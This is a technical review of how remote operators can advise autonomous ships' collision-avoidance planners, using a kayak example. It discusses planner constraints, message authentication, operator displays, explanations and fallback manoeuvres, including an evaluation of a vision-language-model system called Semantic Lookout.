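The effect of wrong advice can be calculated from the same numbers. If the operator gives the warning and the kayak keeps going, the ship turns unnecessarily, at a cost of 5.1 instead of 2. If the planner has detected that the kayak may turn and the operator wrongly says it won't, the ship holds its course at a true cost of 20 instead of 5.2. The false warning adds 3.1 to the cost and the false reassurance adds 14.8, nearly five times as much, so a reassurance needs confirmation more than a warning does.

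### Hard limits and soft penalties

The planner can treat advice as a hard limit, which rules out a manoeuvre, or as a soft penalty, which makes the planner less likely to choose it. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses hard limits for collisions, shallow water and the side on which the collision regulations require the ship to pass. Its planner picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it had planned, and stops the ship if no velocity is permitted.

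The advantage of a hard limit is that no saving in time or fuel can outweigh it. If entering a no-go area instead adds a penalty of 10, the ship will enter whenever avoiding the area would add at least 10 in other penalties, which may surprise an operator who drew the area to protect swimmers. But Johansen and colleagues chose penalties so that their planner can still find the least bad manoeuvre when a collision seems unavoidable, which a planner with only hard limits could not do because it has no way to rank bad options.

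Stopping is not always safe either. In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, the ship was overtaking a slower vessel while two more approached from each side, in a side wind of 5 metres per second. The basic planner would have stopped and waited. When the simulation included the ship's drift in the wind, stopping no longer counted as safe, so the ship made two turns to starboard instead.

Hard limits can also block a manoeuvre that the operator wants. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), Jose, Madsen and colleagues asked four experienced officers to judge proposals from a planner of the kind Johansen and colleagues designed. The officers could only accept a proposal or take over. In a trial with two oncoming vessels, three of the four declined the proposal because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that breaks one of the rules. A planner that treats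 that rule as a hard limit could never carry out such a manoeuvre, so the officers would have to take the controls. If the planner used soft penalties instead, it could carry out the manoeuvre, provided the operator had some way to lower the penalty for that rule.

It therefore seems sensible to make an operator's limits hard when they protect people or keep the ship from running aground, and soft when they express a preference. If hard limits conflict, the planner should report which ones instead of silently dropping one.

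A cue also has to change the prediction before the planner selects which vessels to include in its calculation. To save computation, Patil and colleagues calculate velocity obstacles only for vessels whose predicted closest approach falls below set thresholds of time and distance. With a distance threshold of 200 metres, the kayak would be left out, so a cue applied after this selection would have no effect.

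Patil and colleagues also widen the danger zone to cover errors in another vessel's measured position and velocity. A wide enough margin could in principle replace the operator's cue, but applying it to every kayak would block large parts of a busy channel. To cover a paddler who turns right round, the margin would have to be 3 metres per second in every direction, which also allows for a kayak moving at three times its actual speed. The cue limits the extra caution to one kayak.

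### Checks on the operator's input

The alarm in Huang and colleagues' system leaves the final decision with the operator. Other systems change unsafe inputs. *Tether-Aware Dynamic Collision Avoidance for USV-HROV Systems* (2026) describes a planner for an uncrewed boat tethered to an underwater vehicle. The planner accepts a requested velocity if it is safe and otherwise substitutes the closest safe one. The requests come from guidance software, but a planner could apply the same check to a person's input.

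In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), a human operator deliberately tried to steer a robot arm into traffic cones. The commanded path went as far as 6 centimetres inside a cone, but the arm stayed at least 18 centimetres away while still following the sideways part of the command. This is encouraging, although a robot arm, unlike a ship, can stop almost at once, and the cones were not moving.

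A third approach blends the operator's input with the planner's. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes a legged robot whose planner has a weight of 0.3, which drops to 0.1 whenever the operator moves the joystick. The closest estimated distance to an obstacle's centre was 0.25 metres with blending and 0.16 metres under purely human control. Blending makes sense when the operator and planner choose roughly the same course, but it fails when they choose to pass an obstacle on opposite sides. If the operator chooses a turn of 20 degrees to port and the planner chooses 50 degrees to starboard, the halfway course is 15 degrees to starboard, which would bring the ship too close to the kayak if the kayak turned back.

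Substitution is safer than blending for a ship, but it can mislead the operator into believing that the ship is doing exactly what they asked. The planner should therefore report any change it makes.

These checks are only as reliable as the information they use. Suppose the operator picks a turn of 10 degrees to port but doesn't mark the kayak as likely to turn. If the kayak comes back, the ship's turn is too small, but the planner raises no alarm because it still predicts that the kayak will move away. The operator has to correct the prediction as well as the course for the check to be useful.

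### Delay and expiry

The operator's advice is based on pictures that are already out of date when the advice reaches the ship. Suppose the kayak has just turned back and the operator picks the 20-degree turn to port. Sending the pictures to shore and choosing a course take time, so the ship responds 13 seconds after the pictures were taken. Turning when they were taken would have left 207 metres between the ship and the kayak. Making the same turn 13 seconds later leaves about 184 metres, less than the required 200, so the ship needs to turn about 22 degrees instead. Even a four-second delay uses up the 7-metre margin. The planner therefore has to recheck the chosen course against current positions when the advice arrives.

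Delay has less effect on a cue such as "this kayak may turn", because the planner works out the manoeuvre itself from the latest measurements. Johansen and colleagues already project each obstacle forward from the time the ship last observed it. A planner could treat advice the same way if every message included the time of the picture the operator was looking at.

Advice should also end when it no longer applies. A warning about the kayak is useless once the ship has passed it, and a no-go area around a regatta should not still be there the next morning. A fixed time limit is simple, but it can expire while the ship is still turning away, and the planner may then steer back towards the kayak. It would be better to end the warning once the ship has passed its closest point to the kayak and the distance is growing. For a reassurance, such as a report that a detected object isn't real, a short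 time limit is safer because the ship becomes more cautious again when it expires.

Huang and colleagues had a similar problem without any advice. Their simulated ship returned to its reference velocity as soon as this appeared safe, then turned away again a moment later because it wasn't. They attributed this oscillation mainly to small errors in the approximations behind the collision set. Advice that expires and comes back could have the same effect, which would confuse other crews. The penalty that Johansen and colleagues put on changing manoeuvres would help prevent this.

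A cue can also be lost by accident. If the ship's sensors lose the kayak behind a moored boat and then detect it again, the software may list it as a new object without the operator's warning. The planner should keep the warning active near where the kayak disappeared, or ask the operator to confirm it.

### Conflicting advice and false messages

A vessel traffic service ashore also informs and sometimes instructs ships, usually by voice. *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) points out that autonomous navigation systems generally cannot convert the descriptions in such messages directly into a target to steer for. For now, a person has to identify the object, find its position and enter a waypoint, so the operator would usually notice a conflict before the planner did. If planners start taking spoken instructions directly, they will have to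 detect conflicts themselves.

When two people give conflicting advice, the right response depends on what they disagree about. If one reports a buoy and the other a diver, the planner can allow for both by giving the object more room. If one wants the ship to pass north of a dredger and the other south, the planner can't compromise, because averaging the two would aim the ship at the dredger. It then needs a fixed order of authority, agreed before the voyage. Following the latest message is a poor substitute, since the order of arrival may depend only on the connection.

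The ship also has to verify who sent each message. An attacker who can send false advice could steer a ship without taking direct control, for example by adding no-go areas until only one route remains. Digital signatures can show that a message comes from the remote operations centre and that nobody has altered it. They do not prevent an attacker from recording a genuine "safe to proceed" and sending it again the next day, so each message also needs a timestamp and a number that the ship accepts only once. A correctly signed message can still contain bad advice, for example if a tired operator marks the wrong kayak.

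### When should the planner refuse?

The planner should reject a message that has expired, that it can't authenticate, or that refers to an object it can't identify. It should also reject a waypoint on charted rocks, at least until the operator confirms that the chart is wrong.

Refusing advice because it contradicts the planner's model of its surroundings is harder to justify, since the operator may be trying to correct that model. Suppose the planner has detected an obstacle that doesn't exist, and the operator picks a course straight through it. A planner that refuses every course in its collision set would reject the advice that could correct its error. It should check the course against everything except the disputed object, including depth, other vessels and the ship's ability to turn. If those checks pass, it can ask the operator to confirm that the object isn't there, and perhaps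 slow down until the sensors have a better view.

The check also has to use the full map of dangerous velocities. Huang and colleagues' automatic mode simplifies the irregular safe region to make the search for the best manoeuvre easier, but this leaves out some safe manoeuvres. In an extreme case, the automatic mode may find no solution while an operator can still see one on the map. If the planner tested the operator's choice against the simplified region, it might reject the only safe manoeuvre.

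If the planner refuses the advice, the ship stays on the plan that the operator tried to change. In the kayak case, the gap will fall below 200 metres in about 80 seconds, so the planner has to give its reason for refusing at once, while the operator still has time to rephrase the advice or take control.

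## What must the ship show the operator for the advice to be useful?

Suppose the operator spends three minutes helping another ship, then switches back to the one approaching the kayaks. The kayaks have moved and the ship may have changed course, so advice from memory could be wrong. The operator first has to find out what the ship has detected, what it plans to do and why. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues define automation transparency similarly, as disclosing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

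A display has to direct the operator's attention to the right ship and object, show how the ship perceives its surroundings and what it plans to do, and explain why the planner chose that plan. It can do one of these well and still fail at the others. For example, an alarm can draw the operator's attention to the right ship within a second without showing what that ship is about to do.

### Directing attention

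Alarms on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* did not show its crew what the automation would do. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the ship's four diesel generators registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the automation shut the generators down to protect them from damage. The ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people aboard and came within about ten minutes of running aground.

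*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) bases this account on an interim accident report, a civil protection report and press coverage. Porathe presumes that the engine crew did not realize the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. Sheltered water was half an hour away, but the automation did not prompt the crew to decide whether the shutdown could wait.

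Porathe's remedy is a screen that opens when an alarm sounds and shows only what the operator needs for that alarm. The colour of the border shows whether the operator has to act. An icon shows the kind of problem, such as a ship on the port bow that should give way, and red pie charts count down to when the ship will carry out its own manoeuvre. A line of text gives the planner's analysis and the collision rule that applies. The screen also shows the weather and visibility, which an operator ashore can't observe directly. On *Viking Sky*, a screen like this could have offered to defer the shutdown while displaying the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures.

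The screen is still a concept. The 2023 paper contains a sketch of it, and *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* lists a 2022 version as a prototype that experts walked through. Although a walkthrough can reveal a confusing icon, it can't show whether an operator who has just left another ship will read the screen correctly in ten seconds.

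The countdown also has to start early enough for the operator on duty to respond. Porathe says that whether a handover takes six seconds or six minutes depends on how complex the situation is and how long the operator has been attending to something else. He proposes "operator readiness levels". A centre would schedule each operator for periods of higher readiness, with fewer ships in narrow waters, and lower readiness, with more ships on the open ocean. The ship's software would then have an expected response time to work with. This seems more realistic than one fixed response time for every watch, although an operator scheduled for high readiness may still be busy with another ship.

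None of this helps with the kayak, because the planner detects no problem and no alarm sounds. Colour coding would not help either. The review describes displays that colour each vessel on a five-step scale from no hazard to extreme danger, based on its predicted closest approach and the time until then. With a predicted closest approach of 345 metres, the kayak would probably get one of the low-hazard colours.

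A better cue would show how much the plan depends on the prediction. The software could calculate the closest approach twice, once with the kayak continuing and once with it turning back, and display "345 m, or 0 m if it turns". This doesn't require predicting whether the kayak will turn. In a busy channel, dozens of small craft could make the plan fail by turning, so a sound for each would soon become useless. The display could mark them silently on the chart and sound an alert only when the time to act is running out.

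### Showing the ship's picture and plan

Once the operator is looking at the right object, the display has to show the software's assessment of it. Researchers often arrange this information in layers that match the parts of situation awareness, from what is around the ship to what will happen next.

Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, developed such layers for collision avoidance. He observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know, designed the displays with the help of five, and ran a controlled experiment with 34. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but had no detectable effect on their mental workload. He concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision. The workload result is encouraging because more information on the screen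 could easily have overloaded the navigators, but an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect.

Other results are less consistent. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that participants preferred the transparency layers that helped them foresee what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every part of situation awareness, and the study observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Madsen's slides, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024), list better performance with transparency layers and call the system's projection the most important part. The journal article is more cautious. Its finding about passivity matters a great deal for advice, because an operator who watches the planner's projection and waits for it to come true contributes nothing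 that the planner lacks.

The benefits may also depend on how much the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. In the first two, people performed better when displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear. A collision-avoidance planner is more like the automation in the third experiment, because it decides on a sequence of actions instead of running one pump or valve. This is a reason to test displays on ships before assuming that control-room results apply.

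An operator who sees only the planner's picture may also miss its mistakes. If the chart shows a kayak, an arrow and a dotted line leading away from the ship's track, the mistaken prediction is consistent with everything else on the chart. The evidence against it is in the camera image, where the rest of the group is waiting on the other side of the track. The display should therefore put the camera image next to the planner's prediction so that the operator can compare them.

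The review describes a small test of this in a bridge simulator. The operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre with radar data and a limited-view camera than with radar data alone, and slowed down before making a sharp turn. The operator also said they could have assessed the situation earlier with a full view from the bridge. In a survey the review cites, 11 of 32 participants wanted cameras with a 360-degree view. Both results suggest that operators want evidence the software hasn't already interpreted, though neither shows that cameras prevent collisions.

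Porathe's alarm screen also lets the operator correct the planner's picture. It shows other vessels' possible manoeuvres as dashed lines. If the operator learns something new, for instance from a radio call, they can click one of those lines to change the information the automation uses to make its decision. The kayak case needs very similar input. The operator would click the line on which the kayak turns back, and the planner would use that information to plan the ship's response. But the operator would need to be able to open the screen at any time, as well as have it open when an alarm sounds.

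Porathe has also proposed a way to keep the operator's display working when the connection fails. A copy of the ship's decision software would run in the remote operations centre and receive the same data as the original. During an outage, the copy would continue to project the ship's movements, and the operator would see this projection instead of blank screens. He expects such a simulation to go out of date quickly and has not tested the idea. The copy would also repeat the planner's mistakes, so the operator's screen would still show the kayak paddling away even if the real one did something else. The display would need to make it obvious that the picture is a projection and show how old the last real data are.

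### Explaining the choice

An operator can see a ship's plan clearly and still not understand it. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of a highly automated car that suddenly tells its driver to move into the opposite lane. Most people would refuse if they didn't understand why. An operator with a veto might likewise reject a manoeuvre that is correct but looks strange.

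Jose and colleagues tried to supply the reason with contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this manoeuvre and not that one?" Their software compares the planner's chosen manoeuvre, A, with an alternative, B. The alternative may be the original course or the best manoeuvre of some other type, such as a turn the other way. For each objective in the planner's score, let f(A) and f(B) be the two penalties. The software finds the objective with the largest positive value of

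f(B) − f(A),

which is the one on which A improves most on B. It then fills in a sentence with a related quantity that a navigator would recognise, such as the closest approach or the number of a collision rule.

This selection can hide a disadvantage of the chosen manoeuvre, as the invented scores for the kayak show. The scores are based on the assumption that the waiting group blocks a turn to port, so the planner turns to starboard after the operator's cue. The collision penalty is 0.2 for turning, 20 for holding course and 3 for slowing down. Collision risk is the largest difference in both comparisons, so the explanation would be that the turn keeps the ship further from the kayak. But turning also departs slightly more from the plan than slowing down does, with a penalty of 5 instead of 4. The explanation would omit this because the method considers only objectives on which the chosen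 manoeuvre does better, although the display does list the course and speed for each option.

Before the cue, the software would give the operator no explanation. It simulates the encounter ahead of time in five-second steps and produces an explanation at the first point where the planner would leave the autopilot's course or speed. In the kayak case, the planner would keep both. If the operator could ask why the ship isn't turning, the method's explanation would be that holding course avoids a deviation. This would describe the calculation accurately but omit the assumption that the kayak will keep going. The predicted tracks, which the researchers' interface also displays, would be more useful.

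The four officers in the study watched videos of four encounters on a ferry route and accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. They thought the explanations helped them understand the planner's reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain they had enough information to decide, possibly because the display lacked a camera view and some of the chart and radar information navigators normally use.

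The officers' comments suggest that what is useful to show depends on the encounter. One paid little attention to the explanation in a simple case because the ship's path on the chart was clear enough. Another expected explanations to help when several ships were involved, and even to shorten reaction times. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One considered reduced-speed alternatives unnecessary because navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision. But slowing down is one of the few options in the kayak case if the waiting group blocks a turn to port, so operators should be able to ask about alternatives they wouldn't normally use.

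The study can't show whether explanations improve decisions, because every officer saw them in every encounter. The researchers acknowledge that the positive reactions may be partly due to the display being new. The simulated boat was 8 metres long and highly manoeuvrable. One officer pointed out that the choice of manoeuvre matters more on a large, slow ship, where comparing alternatives might be more useful.

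### Do explanations cost time and create misplaced trust?

Explanations take time to read, and the officers' answers indicated that reading them added to the work of supervising. This does not necessarily contradict van de Merwe's finding on workload, because an explanation can take time to read without taking much effort. A ship can travel 100 metres while the operator spends 20 seconds reading. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, so their study did not measure the effect of this delay.

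A more serious objection is that a good explanation can make a bad plan convincing. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed maritime professionals and students about an imaginary maritime assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of two encounters, one simple and one crowded, and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

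The respondents' trust was moderate and practically the same after both encounters. They mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing positive trust. They also tended to disagree that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. Most of them had no reason to change their minds, because the assistant was always right and their own decisions generally matched the expected ones. Their answers are therefore only weak evidence that people do not simply follow the software. The survey did not test how they would respond to a persuasive explanation of a wrong plan.

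In their written answers, respondents worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves, that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, and that faulty sensors or false satellite positions would lead to wrong advice. Some also mentioned distraction and too many alarms. Others valued the assistant as a second opinion for young officers, though these officers may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

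People's stated trust in a system may not predict whether they rely on it. The review describes simulator training in which 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the systems. Many still kept relying on compromised systems, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned it. The review also concludes that explanations improve understanding more reliably than they improve trust. That may be an advantage, since an operator who understands a bad plan should trust it less.

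An average can hide the harm. Suppose a planner makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% and 60%. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals rejected | 18 | 4.5 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 4 | 6 |
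| Correct decisions | 78 | 89.5 |

The explanations raise the number of correct decisions by more than 11, but operators also accept two more wrong manoeuvres. If accepting a wrong manoeuvre is more than about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good. A trial that counts only correct decisions would not show this harm.

Displays can reduce the risk by showing what would make the plan wrong. "Passes 345 metres from the kayak if it keeps going" gives the operator something to check against the camera, whereas "passes 345 metres from the kayak" encourages acceptance. A general confidence score is less useful. One of Porathe's sketches shows a certainty index of 98 next to the chosen manoeuvre. A planner could give the kayak plan a similarly high score because the sensors have measured the kayak accurately, but the score may not account for the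 chance that the paddler changes course.

### A short cue or a full account?

Practitioners disagree about how much the ship should explain. In the Boundaries of Autonomy trials, some wanted a short cue that would let them decide quickly, while others wanted a full account of the trade-offs. The officers in Jose and colleagues' study also had mixed views on when explanations should appear.

Each group may be right about a different kind of encounter. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to find the kayak and give advice, plus 10 seconds to read a short cue or 40 to read a full account. If the kayak turns back just as the operator starts looking, and the water to port is clear, then the longer the operator takes, the larger the turn the ship has to make.

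| Time until the ship turns | Turn to port needed to stay 200 metres away |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20° |
| 30 seconds, with the short cue | 26° |
| 60 seconds, with the full account | 40° |
| 82 seconds or more | No turn is enough |

The extra half minute of reading adds 14 degrees to the turn, which may be more than the channel allows. In the earlier example of two ships closing at 20 knots, they cover less than 0.2 of the 2 nautical miles between them in that half minute. The operator has three minutes before the turn must start, which is enough time to read why the planner ranks passing behind the other ship highest.

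The time to the hazard could therefore decide which version appears first. The full account fits only if

t<sub>find</sub> + t<sub>read</sub> + t<sub>advise</sub> < T,

where T is the time budget and the other terms are the times needed to find the problem, read the account and give the advice. Otherwise, the screen should show the object, the ship's next action, the assumption behind it and the time left. The full account could stay one click away in both cases.

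What the ship must show also depends on the kind of advice. An operator who marks the kayak as likely to turn hardly needs to know how the planner weighs speed against distance. An operator choosing between a turn and a slower speed needs to know the disadvantages of each. Someone setting priorities for a whole afternoon needs the fullest explanation and usually has time to read it.

The encounters that most need explaining, such as those with several vessels close by in a narrow channel, may leave little time for it. Preparing the explanation in advance, as Jose and colleagues do, gains some time, but the predictions behind it become less reliable the further ahead the software looks. Speech may also help, because the operator can listen while watching the chart. According to the review, spoken prompts improved novice navigators' situation awareness and decisions in a simulator. Experienced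 operators supervising several ships might find the voice another distraction.

The review proposes adapting explanations to the operator as well as the encounter. Its framework would estimate the operator's state from signs such as slow responses, workload and recent interventions, then choose whether to show an overview, reasons, uncertainties, alternatives or an emergency display. This could help an overloaded operator, but the software might misread the signs, since an operator who has stopped clicking may be asleep or studying the camera image. A display that keeps changing is also harder to learn. Until someone has tested the full framework, a rule that uses only the time left seems a better starting point.

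Even that rule depends on how the software calculates the time. It should use the most dangerous movement the kayak could plausibly make, which leaves the operator less than 82 seconds. If it used the planner's prediction instead, the kayak would never count as a hazard, T would have no limit, and the operator would get a long, full account.

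## What should the ship do while it waits for the operator?

An operator may need half a minute to find the kayak and read a short cue, and a ship travelling at 5 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. The ship therefore needs a fallback manoeuvre, a short, cautious action that it takes by itself after an alert and continues until the operator acts or the alert clears. The manoeuvre has to avoid immediate danger, but it should also give the operator more time and ensure that the advice can still affect the outcome.

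### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping to wait can be risky, at least for remotely driven cars. Many designs for these cars brake to a standstill when the connection drops. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this from about 186,000 starting scenes based on recorded city traffic. They found high rates of collision with the car behind, whose driver sees no red light or pedestrian and so can't anticipate the braking. The simulation shows that such collisions are plausible, but Brettin and colleagues warn that it doesn't estimate how often they would happen on real roads. Braking more gently gives the driver behind more time to react, but makes the car more likely to hit something ahead.

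A ship in a narrow channel can have the same problem. If another ship is following 500 metres behind at 5 metres per second and the ship in front stops dead, the following ship reaches it in 100 seconds. If the ship in front slows to 2 metres per second instead, this takes 167 seconds. The following ship's crew would normally turn or slow down, but they may not have room to turn, and a large ship needs a long distance to stop.

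Unlike a car, a stopped ship also drifts. If it is a distance s from the bank and drifts towards it at speed u, it runs aground after

t = s / u.

Covering 100 metres at half a metre per second takes 200 seconds. Captains in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues took an average of 174 seconds to respond to an emergency, which would leave 26 seconds to get the ship moving again.

A ship holding position uses its thrusters to counter the wind and current, unlike one that has simply stopped. A small ferry with several swivelling thrusters can do this, but a cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder generally can't, since its rudder has little effect at low speed.

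The least dangerous option available may still be dangerous, and the terminology partly reflects this. A study for EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, describes the "Minimum Risk Condition" of an autonomous ship as a "safe(r)" state. For road vehicles, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a distinction by Stolte and colleagues, under which a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still face more risk than is acceptable.

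### Four ways to wait

The table compares four waiting behaviours. The distances assume that the kayak turns back now and that the ship changes course or speed instantly.

| Behaviour | Closest approach to the kayak | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0 m | Other crews are relying on the ship to hold its course | The present course is the danger |
| Slow to 2 metres per second | 216 m | There is time, and the ship still steers well | Strong wind or current, or a ship close behind |
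| Stop and hold position | 600 m | Sheltered water and suitable thrusters | The ship drifts, blocks a channel or stops beside the hazard |
| Move to a safer place (here, 20 degrees to port) | 207 m | Clear water or a known waiting area is nearby | The software misjudges which place is safer |

Stopping looks best for the kayak. Even a ship that needs 250 metres to stop would come to rest 350 metres short of the kayak's path. Slowing down is less drastic and still gives the operator much more time, because the ship would take 300 seconds instead of 120 to reach that path.

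A ship with right of way should hold its course and speed while it waits for the operator, as the collision regulations generally require. Stopping unexpectedly can disrupt the other ship's manoeuvre.

No default suits every place, so designers could set a different one for each stretch of the voyage. A ship could hold position in a sheltered harbour, slow down in a wide channel and continue to a waiting area in a strait. The right choice may also depend on what is happening nearby. Holding position is sensible near a swimmer but dangerous next to a burning boat, and a planner that uses only positions and speeds can't distinguish these cases.

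### How Semantic Lookout works

Christensen and colleagues built a system called Semantic Lookout that uses a camera image to choose what the ship should do while it waits. They argue that a vessel can't always stop to wait for an operator, and that stopping can increase the danger. In their design, a fast monitor raises an alert, a slower model picks a fallback manoeuvre, and the operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

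The monitor checks whether a scene is unusual. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input, describes the camera image in one sentence. Other software converts the sentence into a list of numbers, e, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. It then compares e with the lists e<sub>i</sub> for 1,000 ordinary scenes and calculates

anomaly score = 1 − max cos(e, e<sub>i</sub>),

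where cos is close to 1 for sentences that mean nearly the same thing. The monitor raises an alert if the score exceeds 0.2375, a threshold that about 95% of the ordinary scenes stay below. It can check an image every one or two seconds.

In a small test, the monitor flagged all ten artificially edited hazards, such as a burning dock, and about 4% of 100 ordinary images. With only ten hazards, the true detection rate could be as low as about 72%. At that 4% false alarm rate, each ship would raise between 72 and 144 false alarms an hour if each check were independent. Consecutive images are very similar, so false alarms would probably come in fewer, longer bursts, but an operator with six ships could still get far too many.

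The monitor would probably not raise an alert for the kayak either. Kayaks are common in channels, and a one-sentence description is unlikely to mention that one may turn back to rejoin its group.

After an alert, the software identifies the water in a single camera image and generates short, straight paths ahead of the vessel. It keeps a path only if every visible point on it is on water and at least 40 pixels from anything else. Because distant objects look smaller, 40 pixels represent the least distance near the vessel, so the margin is smallest on the water the vessel will reach first. The software draws up to 15 of the remaining paths on the image and numbers them, with 0 for holding position.

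A vision-language model receives this image and picks a number. It also describes what is in the scene, why it matters and what to do, in at most 15 words each. If the model fails to answer, gives an invalid answer or has no safe path to choose from, the vessel holds position. Otherwise the vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot, and the model does not replan. The software fixes the path to the map at the moment of the alert so that it doesn't shift while the model works.

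The system assumes the ship starts from rest, so it does not address what the ship should do while the model is working. In the 16 seconds that the best-performing model took, the ship in the kayak example would travel 80 metres. A moving ship would therefore need a simpler reaction first, such as slowing down.

When the operator moves the joystick, the software combines the two commands as

F = (1 − α)M + (0.5 + 0.5α)H,

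where M is the ship's command, H is the operator's, and α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. The operator's input has an effect immediately, but at first it counts only half, while the ship's still counts in full. If the operator pushes equally hard in the opposite direction, the ship's command prevails for the first third of the transition. In an emergency, even a short delay of this kind could confuse the operator.

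### Could the models read the scene?

Christensen and colleagues tested 21 model configurations on the 40 harbour scenes, with ten scenes each for a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire, and a warning or restriction sign. The flags and people were real, but the researchers used an image model to add the fires and signs to real photographs.

Another model compared each description with a correct one written by a person and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Recognising the hazard counted for half, and the reason and the proposed action for a quarter each. GPT-5 scored 0.87 with both high and medium reasoning effort, taking 59 and 30 seconds respectively. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in less than 6 seconds, so the extra time brought little benefit on average.

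The scores behind the average vary widely by hazard. The best score was 0.99 for both fires and signs, but only 0.62 for diver's flags. Some descriptions recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which sounds reasonable, but didn't identify the hazard. An operator reading them wouldn't learn that there may be people under the water.

The judge was also GPT-5. It wasn't shown which company's model had written each description, but it may still have favoured wording like its own.

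### Did they choose a good path?

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people marked the acceptable options in each scene and picked the best one. The researchers counted an option as acceptable if at least 60% of them agreed, and allowed up to three "best" options when people disagreed.

GPT-5 with low reasoning effort did best. Its majority choice from three attempts was acceptable in 27 of the 40 scenes (68%) and one of the best options in 19. Always holding position was acceptable in 18 scenes and best in 15. Always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 20 but best in 5. Keeping the present heading was acceptable in 5 and never best.

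The paper's results for each hazard show where the advantage came from. Each figure is the number of acceptable choices out of ten.

| Rule or model | Fire (edited) | Sign (edited) | Diver's flag (real) | Person in the water (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Always hold position | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Always furthest to starboard | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

In the 20 scenes with real hazards, always going to starboard was acceptable in 14, and the model's choice was acceptable in 11. The model picked one of the best options in six of the 20, and the starboard rule did so in one. Most of the model's overall lead in acceptable choices came from edited images, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge may have been easier.

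Eight of the 21 configurations did no better than always holding position, including GPT-4.1, which had described the scenes well. The researchers also chose the best configuration using the same 40 scenes on which they report its result, so it may do worse on new ones. A ship would probably do better to use simple rules by default and a model's reading of the scene only to rule out options that have become dangerous.

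### Distance from the fires

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the vessel moving at 1 knot and measured how much its distance from the fire had changed after 60 seconds. The model's choices moved it 3.5 metres further away on average. Keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer and going to starboard 2.9 metres closer, while holding position left the distance unchanged.

More than half of the model's total gain came from one scene, which had an increase of 19.5 metres. After the first ten seconds, the vessel was on average slightly closer to the fire than when it started. The simulation assumed that the fire stayed in one place and did not count the time the model took to answer. The results suggest that the model tends to move the vessel in the right direction, but 3.5 metres would make little difference near a large fire.

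### The harbour trial

Christensen and colleagues then ran the system five times on milliAmpere, a 5-metre research ferry, in a sheltered harbour. Each run used a diver's flag on a buoy, and the researchers triggered the alert by hand, so the runs did not test the monitor. GPT-5 with medium effort took about 30 seconds to choose a path. The ferry followed it, and then a person ashore took over with the joystick and brought it to a dock.

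The five people who took over also tried the display. None had operated a boat remotely before, and three had no boating experience. The researchers asked them to imagine being responsible for ten ferries, but brought them to the controls only after the ferry had begun its manoeuvre. All five took over safely, though several couldn't tell whether the ferry was already acting or only making a suggestion.

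The participants also found the model's text too long and had to divide their attention between the map and the camera picture. They wanted the hazard and the ferry's path drawn on the camera picture. They often overlooked the map marker and the timer that showed where and when the ferry had detected the hazard. The study used five participants from inside the project and one kind of hazard, so it is useful for improving the display but can't show how well operators would perform.

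The trial shows that the parts work together on a real vessel, which a test on photographs could not show. The trial does not cover night, rain or glare, and the forward camera does not show whether there is an escape route behind the vessel. A large ship would also respond much more slowly than a 5-metre ferry with four thrusters.

### Confirming or replacing the path

Semantic Lookout gives the operator only a joystick, so an operator who disagrees with the chosen path has to take over the steering. The software already has up to 15 numbered paths that passed its checks. If the operator could confirm the chosen path or pick another by number, the ferry could keep steering itself.

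This would let the operator advise the ferry during the fallback manoeuvre. It should work as a veto, so that the ferry can start following its own choice immediately. An operator with several ships could correct one of them with a single input and then move on, without steering it to a dock. The operator would still need the joystick when all 15 paths are bad.

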